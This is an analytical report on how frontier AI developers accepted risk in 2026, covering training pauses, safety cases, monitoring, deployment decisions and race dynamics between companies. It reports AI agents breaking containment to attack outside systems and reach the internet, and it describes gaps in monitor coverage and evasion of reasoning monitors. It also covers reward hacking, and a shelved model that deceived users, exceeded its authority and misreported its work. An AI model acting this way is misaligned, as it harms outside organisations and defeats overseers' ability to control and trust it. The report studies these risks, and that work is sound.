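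Even a good auditor takes over only part of the first role, because someone still has to decide whether the public should bear the danger that the audit confirms. Without waiting for a new law, developers could make that decision more demanding by naming the person who accepts each risk, setting an end date for every acceptance, and sending larger or longer risks to the board. They could also give staff who evaluate models a budget that product managers do not control and the right to take a formal dissent to directors.

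Even with these changes, the company would still be accepting a danger on behalf of everyone else. A government could make that decision instead, by requiring developers to get a regulator's permission before deploying their most dangerous models. Elected officials have a better claim to speak for the public than executives do, but they would also want the economic and military advantages of a powerful model, which could make them as optimistic about the risk as the company. A licence from one government would also give people in other countries no say, though a pandemic or a large cyberattack could reach them just as easily.

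## Starting or resuming an AI training run

An AI developer has to accept some of the danger from a new model long before deciding whether to release it. Much of that danger comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped RL training of its most advanced models for safety reasons, and each time it had to decide what would justify restarting.

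### Why training can be dangerous

A model in training keeps changing while the developer assesses it, so test results from a saved copy, called a checkpoint, may be out of date by the time they arrive. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level. During the 25 days in between, the company had to choose safeguards without being sure which level applied.

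Training can also change the model's aims, meaning the outcomes its behaviour tends to produce. RL rewards whatever scores well, which may include "reward hacking", or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. If a model cheats once in 10,000 attempts and the cheating scores better than honest work, further training will make it cheat more often.

Developers also have to design safeguards for a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests that it could not have written without seeing those failures, added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end, and then restored limited access.

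Many RL tasks let the model run code and use other software tools, so it can affect real computers during training. At Sellafield, crews could first try out their equipment without radioactive material. An AI developer can rehearse with a smaller or older model, but that model may lack the abilities that make the new one dangerous.

The extra danger from a dam repair ends once the crew has refilled the trench, but a training run leaves behind a more capable model. The rise in risk is therefore temporary only if better safeguards or better behaviour make up for the model's greater abilities.

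### The July incident and the two-week pause

During testing in July, OpenAI models planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, as Fortune (2026) reports. Containment meant to keep the models away from outside systems had failed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had compromised its research infrastructure.

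According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company then paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, before deciding case by case which work could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Before continuing, staff had to strengthen the research environments, test them with simulated attacks, and extend the monitoring.

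Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. It then began requiring monitoring for all RL training and testing with tools of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. The announcement gives no results to show how well these controls work.

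According to OpenAI, monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. That figure is awkward for the company because, under the ALARP duty, if an operator has the resources to begin installing a precaution within weeks of an accident, the precaution was probably reasonably practicable beforehand. OpenAI can reply that it had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, and that the need for wider monitoring is easier to see in hindsight. A British nuclear operator would have had to justify such a choice before the work began.

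Some research continued during the pause, as OpenAI explained in September. The company first moved safety and alignment work (making a model behave as its developers intend) into the new environments. That order makes sense, because stopping all research would also have delayed the work needed to make later models safer.

### Restarting the largest run

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two-week pause so that it could first check its safeguards with smaller runs and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

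The most relevant evidence came from a test modelled on the July incident. Researchers gave models very hard cyber tasks and left them an opening to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

That is a large improvement, but it supports the restart less than it seems to. The runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the model it tested was not the model the run would produce. A clean record also cannot rule out rare failures. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, the usual statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. A hundred clean tests would show only that the rate is probably below 3 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million clean tests, and a training run of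 ten million attempts could still produce ten failures at that rate.

These were OpenAI's own tests. Outside researchers had finished a review of its monitoring on 11 August, but they had assessed the older system.

### The September pause

In September an internal research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. But according to OpenAI's statement, as quoted in The Tribune, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which means the pause began on 20 September. That is also a more likely date for the incident than 2 September, unless OpenAI waited 18 days to react.

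The pause began 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Whether or not the model came from that run, the incident showed that the controls OpenAI introduced in August did not reliably keep its models off the internet.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI made resumption depend on security tests, repairs and better systems for monitoring and shutting down models. It also barred internet access during frontier training. To test the defences, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings, and escaped to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and reported flaws to the software's maintainers. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

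This is better evidence than the company offered in August, since it includes failures as well as precautions. But a route that is hard to exploit might still exist, and RL makes models better at hard tasks. Finding many flaws in a short time also suggests that others remain. Software engineers sometimes estimate how many are left by comparing two independent searches. If each team finds 20 flaws and 10 of them are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 10 are left. If 18 of the 20 were the same, almost none would be left by this estimate. OpenAI could greatly strengthen its case for resuming by publishing a comparison like this.

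The public learned about these tests on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. METR and Redwood Research, the two non-profits that had reviewed the older monitoring, had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the problems they had found.

Anthropic also slowed its training, delaying the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage. In pretraining, which usually comes before any RL, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic said its decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A six-week delay gives a company time to improve its safeguards, but the delay alone is not evidence that it has done so.

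### What the outside reviewers checked

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on computers that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions.

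They also estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the relevant agent traffic inside OpenAI was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If the monitors detected nine out of ten incidents in the traffic they covered, they would detect between 68 and 85 per cent of all incidents. Even that range assumes that agents misbehave equally often in monitored and unmonitored traffic, whereas an agent trying to avoid detection would misbehave where it wasn't monitored.

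OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers examined the monitoring only as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. Their work is good evidence that the old system had gaps, but it cannot show that the safeguards in place on 28 August or 1 October were good enough.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. They expected future reviews to be more open.

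In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo was to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims. These are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

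If monitors cannot detect the reasoning behind subversion, finding no attempts during internal use is much weaker evidence that none took place. A useful assessment would therefore have to establish first that monitors can detect this reasoning.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but points out that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

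### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case for the run, like those nuclear operators write. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not the later use of the model inside or outside the company.

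The documentation covers three kinds of safeguard. Alignment training is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, partly by finding and repairing tasks that reward cheating. Containment limits what the model can reach. Monitoring detects bad behaviour that the other two do not prevent.

OpenAI also wants to protect the evidence the case depends on. Developers should track whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, and set levels of this awareness that would block further progress. The automated graders should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training might teach the model to hide its intentions, and the monitors that read this reasoning would become less useful.

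*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), gives the fullest account of how OpenAI wants to manage a training run. Someone who did not write the safety case looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, a safety lead and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff fail to acknowledge a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

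Individual vetoes are a stronger check than a majority vote. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5 per cent of the time. In practice, the chance would be lower, because colleagues who read the same evidence tend to miss the same things. The dissent report could help most here by giving the reviewers a second source of evidence.

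OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still putting the guidelines into practice. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was not sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be a huge improvement if the company fully carried them out.

OpenAI said by 18 November that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In the research stage, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it is not yet confident that the model will behave well. It keeps frontier training off the live internet and has its strongest models continually try to break out. OpenAI had already required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more of its staff could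 use it.

### How the plans compare with engineering practice

Dam builders, nuclear operators and their regulators ask mostly the same questions about a temporary rise in risk. OpenAI answers some of them better than others in its plans.

| Requirement | OpenAI's approach | What an engineer would also ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Judge whether the safeguards suit the model's abilities and access | The risk that the run adds, compared with delaying or cancelling it |
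| Options considered | Smaller runs before the largest one in August | Reasons for rejecting a smaller run, fewer tools or a later start |
| Ceiling | Stronger safeguards once a model reaches the Critical level | A level of danger at which the run has to stop |
| Duration | A pause if a new flaw undermines the safety case | An amount of training after which approval expires |
| Means of reversal | Automatic pauses and a rapid stop | Proof that the stop works against a model that resists it |
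| Acceptance | Review by senior leaders, each with a veto | Agreement from someone outside the company |

The most important gap is probably the baseline, meaning the risk of waiting. A silo of radioactive waste becomes more dangerous while its owner waits, but an untrained model does not. Leaving aside what competitors might do, the closest comparison is an airline that can ground its aircraft. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused great cost and delay, but this does not show that continuing would have been safer than waiting.

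OpenAI has a stronger case on reversal, because a developer can halt a run and return to an earlier checkpoint, whereas a dam builder cannot restore the old embankment overnight. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction.

Deciding to stop a run takes longer than the stop itself, which takes 35 seconds. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. A dangerous action could therefore continue for an hour before anyone ordered the stop. Pausing at the alert and investigating afterwards would cut that to 30 minutes. Ten false alarms a week, each stopping a run for 30 minutes, would take up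 5 of the week's 168 hours, or about 3 per cent.

Stopping a training run quickly and restoring an old checkpoint do not undo harm to outside organisations whose systems an agent has already entered. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

An expiry date would suit training less well than a repair, because a model doesn't change during two months of waiting but might become much more capable in two days of intensive training. It would make more sense for approval to expire after a set amount of training, or when test scores rise by a set amount. The team would then renew the safety case before continuing.

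InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They also want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

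OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its perplexity barely changed. Outsiders also can't check the company's published figures, because they come from internal code. Perplexity would need to be combined with tests of dangerous abilities to limit danger.

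### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a more explicit rule about when to proceed. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to decide in advance how they will judge whether "systemic risks" are acceptable. These are large-scale risks from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

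For each such risk, the company defines measurable tiers based at least on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it may go on to develop, sell or use the model only if it is. If the risk is unacceptable, or seems likely to become so soon, the company must act before continuing, for example by strengthening its safeguards and reassessing the risk.

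The company must also leave a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model, abilities that improve after the tests, and safeguards that fail or that someone gets around.

Suppose a dangerous tier begins at a score of 60 on some test. Testers might underestimate the model by 8 points, and the model might gain 5 points between monthly tests. The company should then treat 60 − 8 − 5 = 47 as its limit. If it tested weekly, the model would gain little more than 1 point between tests, and the limit could rise to about 51. Testing more often thus lets a company train further with the same caution.

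This margin addresses the main difficulty with training, that the test results describe an earlier model. By contrast, OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical level. Read literally, the duty begins when the model is already dangerous. OpenAI acted more cautiously with Astra, tightening its controls on 7 August when it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

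The Code's weakness is that companies write their own criteria and choose their own margins, with no standard limit like HSE's. How far it covers training also depends on how companies apply it. OpenAI's governance framework applies its process for systemic risks to models deployed externally, and in some cases to models deployed internally that might get around human oversight. On that description, an unreleased model in training would fall mainly under the company's own safety rules.

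### Whether engineering rules carry over to AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued early on for borrowing safety cases from older industries. It proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as part of development. However, it focused mainly on deployment, and training is harder to fit into a safety case.

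*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on safety engineering and law and aims to rethink the foundations of AI safety cases. It treats a safety case as an argument about deploying a system in a given context. During training, the system is still changing, so an argument about today's checkpoint may be out of date next week.

A developer could avoid this problem by writing the safety case about the training environment instead of the model. It could argue that its isolation and monitoring will contain any model up to a stated level of hacking ability, and commit to stopping the run before the model reaches that level. Engineers similarly build a cofferdam to withstand a flood of a certain size, without knowing which flood will come. The developer could test its claim, but only against attackers that already exist.

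OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Perhaps more importantly, a model that recognises a test may act differently from how it would in real use. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence for an AI model than for a dam, since water behaves the same whether or not an engineer is measuring it. Safety engineers may have more to learn here from people who protect banks and computer networks against intelligent attackers.

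The lack of credible probabilities is a more serious obstacle for ALARP. Suppose that a safeguard costs £20 million and reduces the chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. One expert thinks it reduces that chance by 1 in 1,000. It would then prevent 10 deaths on average, worth £20 million at £2 million each. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £200 million. Another expert puts the reduction at 1 in a million. The developer would then have to spend only up to £200,000, and could leave the safeguard out. Nuclear engineers can narrow such disagreements with records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have few comparable records, and their systems change too quickly for old records to stay relevant.

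In 2024 Koessler and colleagues recommended that developers use limits on risk to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds for their decisions, because estimates of risk were not reliable enough. This compromise makes decisions easier, but someone still has to guess how much risk each level of capability brings when setting the thresholds. In 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still described frontier AI risk management as a set of open problems.

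Defenders of ALARP can answer that the duty seldom depends on a calculation. The operator bears the burden of proof, so a developer that cannot estimate a precaution's benefit has not justified omitting it. Applied strictly, this rule would require every conceivable safeguard, which regulators avoid by relying on good practice. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and a regulator could ask every other developer to do the same or explain why its alternative is as safe.

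The difficulty is that a few AI companies would set their own standard. ONR can draw on decades of design codes and on engineers who do not work for the operator. In AI, what counts as good practice changed between July and October of one year, after two containment failures at one company.

Nobody can reliably estimate the yearly chance that an AI model will cause a disaster, but a developer can partly make up for this by measuring how often a model gets out of its restricted environment, what share of its activity goes unmonitored, and how many minutes pass before someone stops it. OpenAI's two known failures, in July and September, are too few to predict the next three months, particularly as the company changed its safeguards in between. But they would be enough to trigger a rule, set before the run began, that a second escape within six months stops training until an outside reviewer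 has checked the repairs.

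## Deploying AI systems when others may go ahead anyway

After training a model, the developer has to decide who may use it. The process OpenAI described on 18 November 2026 has one safety review before internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems) and another before external deployment. Engineers would call these reviews hold points, because work has to stop until someone shows that the model meets named conditions. Each deployment removes some of the protection the developer has relied on so far, so the developer needs a replacement before going ahead.

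### From research to release

OpenAI uses alignment, monitoring, sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions. Sandboxing matters most in research. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI automatically halts training work if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. But an isolated model is of little use to staff. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, employees can give a model in internal deployment access to the wider internet, Slack messages, code and the company's internal infrastructure. For models with this access, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. It is particularly concerned that models may get round restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

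After release, the company no longer chooses the users, and some of them will want to do harm.

| Move | What weakens | What has to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Research to internal deployment | Isolation from the internet and from company systems | Tested alignment, limited permissions and live monitoring |
| Internal to external deployment | Control over who uses the model and why | Blocking of dangerous requests, monitoring on a much larger scale, and a way to withdraw access |

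Some invented figures illustrate how much the other protections must improve when one is removed. Suppose that a model attempts something harmful in 1 task out of 10,000, a sandbox contains 99% of those attempts, and monitors stop 90% of the rest. Harm then results from 1 task in 10 million. Without the sandbox, it results from 1 in 100,000. To restore the original rate, the developer would need a model that misbehaves one-hundredth as often, monitors that miss one-hundredth as many attempts, or a combination, such as a tenfold improvement in each. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the protections fail independently, and a model that is good at escaping sandboxes may also be good at hiding from monitors.

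Releasing a system also multiplies the number of tasks it is given. If 1 task in 100,000 has a harmful result, a company whose staff set 100,000 tasks a day would have about one incident a day, and there would be about a thousand a day if the public set 100 million.

A release can also be hard to reverse. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off, but by then customers may depend on it and other companies may have trained their own models on its answers (distillation). If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with a copy can keep using it.

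### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more prone to exceeding its authority. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

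Both faults matter more after release, because users often can't check an agent's work and have to rely on its report of what it did. They would also have been hard to fix with blocking safeguards, since the requests could be harmless.

The hold point worked, in that OpenAI cancelled a product it had planned to sell because of test results, even though Anthropic had a strong competing model, Claude Opus 5.5. But OpenAI's loss was limited, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the cancelled product's underlying model for further reinforcement learning. Altman described the cancellation as a decision in the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company can fairly easily hold back a product that its customers would dislike, but it is harder to hold back a model that they would love and that carries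 a small chance of disaster.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reviews its system card, the safety document published with the model, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This is similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI presumably judged the new fault milder, but an outsider would need to know the pass mark to tell whether the model had improved enough or the company had become more lenient.

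GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its step-by-step reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI released externally after finding that it met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The evidence from alignment tests and monitoring therefore became less dependable at a time when OpenAI needed it more.

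Test awareness does not always make a model look better, however. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use. On that evidence, tests are more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often a model will misbehave, and a release decision depends on that estimate.

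### What the companies' rules allow

Nine of the twelve company policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. If one developer stops, however, a competitor may still release a similar model with weaker protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for that situation.

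OpenAI's is in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach a year later. The clause applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area, subject to three conditions:

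- it must "assess that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it must publicly acknowledge the change;
- it must "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

The company's reason is that a rival's release may raise the baseline risk and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve.

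If a rival has already released an unprotected model, releasing another may add little risk, but this argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose the rival's model gives attackers a 1 per cent chance each year of carrying out a major attack. If OpenAI released an equally capable model, the same attackers might gain little from having two, and the chance might rise to 1.1 per cent. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, two models that each have a 1 per cent chance of escaping have a combined chance of about 2 per cent. OpenAI's model then adds about as much risk as it would if the rival had released nothing.

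The third condition prevents a downward spiral between two companies that both follow the rule, because they can't each be less careful than the other. It doesn't protect either of them from a third company with no such rule, whose standards would become the minimum for all. The word "meaningfully" is also a weak point. If ten developers each added a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, each might call its own contribution small, but together they would add a full point.

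Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, though a footnote let it lower those safeguards if a rival was already creating a serious risk. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it considers itself the leader and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. It argues that if careful companies stopped alone, they would lose their ability to do safety research and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

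Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, had been harsher about OpenAI's clause in 2025, taking it as a sign that competition governs the company's decisions.

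Anthropic's condition is also awkward to apply. If two companies are nearly level, each can honestly believe that the other is ahead, and then neither has to delay. A company that is clearly ahead has more time to delay, but it could also lose the most revenue by doing so.

### Why a British nuclear operator could not use this argument

Under Britain's ALARP duty, an operator may weigh only the risks and costs of its own undertaking. It couldn't justify leaving out a fire system by arguing that another company would otherwise store the same waste without one. Even if that were true, it would have no bearing on whether the operator could reasonably fit one.

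If the duty applied to AI, a developer would have to justify each missing safeguard by weighing its cost against the harm it would prevent. A rival's lack of the same safeguard would not count as a justification. A regulator could still consider wider factors, as ONR sometimes may. The company would then have to make its argument about rivals openly, to a public body that does not earn money from the release.

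Defenders of the AI companies can say that the comparison with nuclear plants is unfair, because shutting one plant does not usually make the plant next door more dangerous, whereas a careful AI developer that stops may lose its customers and its influence over industry standards to a careless one. That is a real loss, but it depends on two guesses that every developer is likely to believe about itself: that it is more careful than its competitors, and that staying in the race lets it improve their conduct.

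### A game with two developers

A simple game shows why even developers who dislike the risk may go ahead. Developers A and B each have a new model ready to release. Each release causes both developers an expected harm of 2, for example from accidents or a backlash against the industry. It also shifts customers and investment worth 3 from the rival to the developer that releases. If A proceeds alone, it gets 3 − 2 = +1, and B gets −3 − 2 = −5. If both proceed, the transfers cancel and each suffers the harm from two releases, for a total of −4.

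| | B holds | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| A proceeds | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

A does better by proceeding whether B holds (+1 instead of 0) or proceeds (−4 instead of −5). B faces the same payoffs, so both proceed and get −4 each, when both could have had 0 by holding. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A's release adds 2 to the harm on each side, whatever B does. A would be right to predict that B will go ahead, which explains why A would lose out by holding back, but it does not show that A's release is harmless.

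The table leaves out everyone except the developers. Suppose each release also does an expected harm of 20 to the public. The developers' payoffs stay the same, so both still proceed, and the public suffers an expected harm of 40. If a court or a law made each developer pay more than 1 of the 20 it causes, proceeding would no longer be worthwhile. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about incidents during training. He could accept some damage to outsiders if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for it and did so, but he sees unbounded damage as very different.

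Developers may also disagree about the harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg point out that when any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all. If five developers each had an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one released it would be 67 per cent. Adding careful developers to these five would not lower that figure.

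Real companies don't always behave as the game predicts. OpenAI stopped training in September without knowing what its competitors would do, and Anthropic delayed its new models by six weeks. The payoffs were probably different by then, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new laws or the loss of important staff. In the game, each side also decides only once, without knowing the other's choice, and a good agreement can change both conditions.

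### What an agreement would have to include

A promise to hold does not help by itself, because A still gains 1 by breaking it if B keeps its word. A penalty greater than 1 would make holding the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors might miss a violation, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 1. With a penalty of 4, inspectors would need to catch more than a quarter of violations.

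Repeated interaction can deter developers from breaking an agreement, as a penalty would. Suppose the developers face the same choice with every new model, and each holds until it finds that the other has proceeded, after which it always proceeds. Breaking the agreement brings +1 once and then −4 in every later round. This leaves a developer worse off overall if it gives the next round more than a fifth of the weight it gives the present one. If the weight is four-fifths, the threat still works when a violation goes unnoticed for up to seven rounds. The threat fails if one release could give its maker a permanent lead, because there would be no later rounds in which to punish it. Some people expect an AI that can improve itself to provide such a lead.

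After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested an informal version in which Anthropic could reciprocate by holding back its next large models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. He did not want an official commitment, because competitors that agree to withhold products may break competition law. In his view, companies avoid that problem if they are responding to a law or a lawsuit.

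In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The order makes sense because companies can inspect each other's conduct before they agree on limits, and they need that inspection to enforce any limits they set.

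On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he expects that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that capabilities might then improve faster than monitoring. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits that could rise over time, with proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold.

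NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted common rules because it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, and because its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to say the same.

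In the game, such a rule would define "proceeding" precisely enough for others to recognise a breach. It would still need a numerical limit, an inspector and a penalty. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might start. Altman called the plan a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is probably right if each developer judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if an independent body decides when a limit may rise.

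Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body could set the first threshold, but companies outside it could take customers from its members. The agreement therefore works only if the three developers are far enough ahead or if governments extend the rules to everyone else. In the United States, extending the rules depends partly on a new Democratic Congress and on President Trump, who opposes broad restrictions.

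Inspection has made more progress. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess both alignment and monitoring at OpenAI, concentrating on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Assessors face limits on what they may publish. Mowshowitz explains that Apollo Research can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, however, Apollo may say so, which gives competitors useful information.

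Some kinds of openness could make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can finish sooner by skimping on safety, and found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting safety a little might put it ahead. OpenAI has started publishing its models' perplexity, which gives rivals information about their capability. Inspectors' reports on safeguards are more likely to ease the pressure to race, since they show that a competitor is also giving up speed for safety.

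### Risks of waiting and risks of crossing

Society as a whole faces a similar choice about how fast to develop advanced AI, except that not proceeding is also dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. A "state risk" comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, a civilisation that cannot deflect asteroids faces roughly twice the risk of a strike over two centuries as over one. A "step risk" comes from making a particular transition and ends when the transition does. Its size need not depend on how long the transition takes. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

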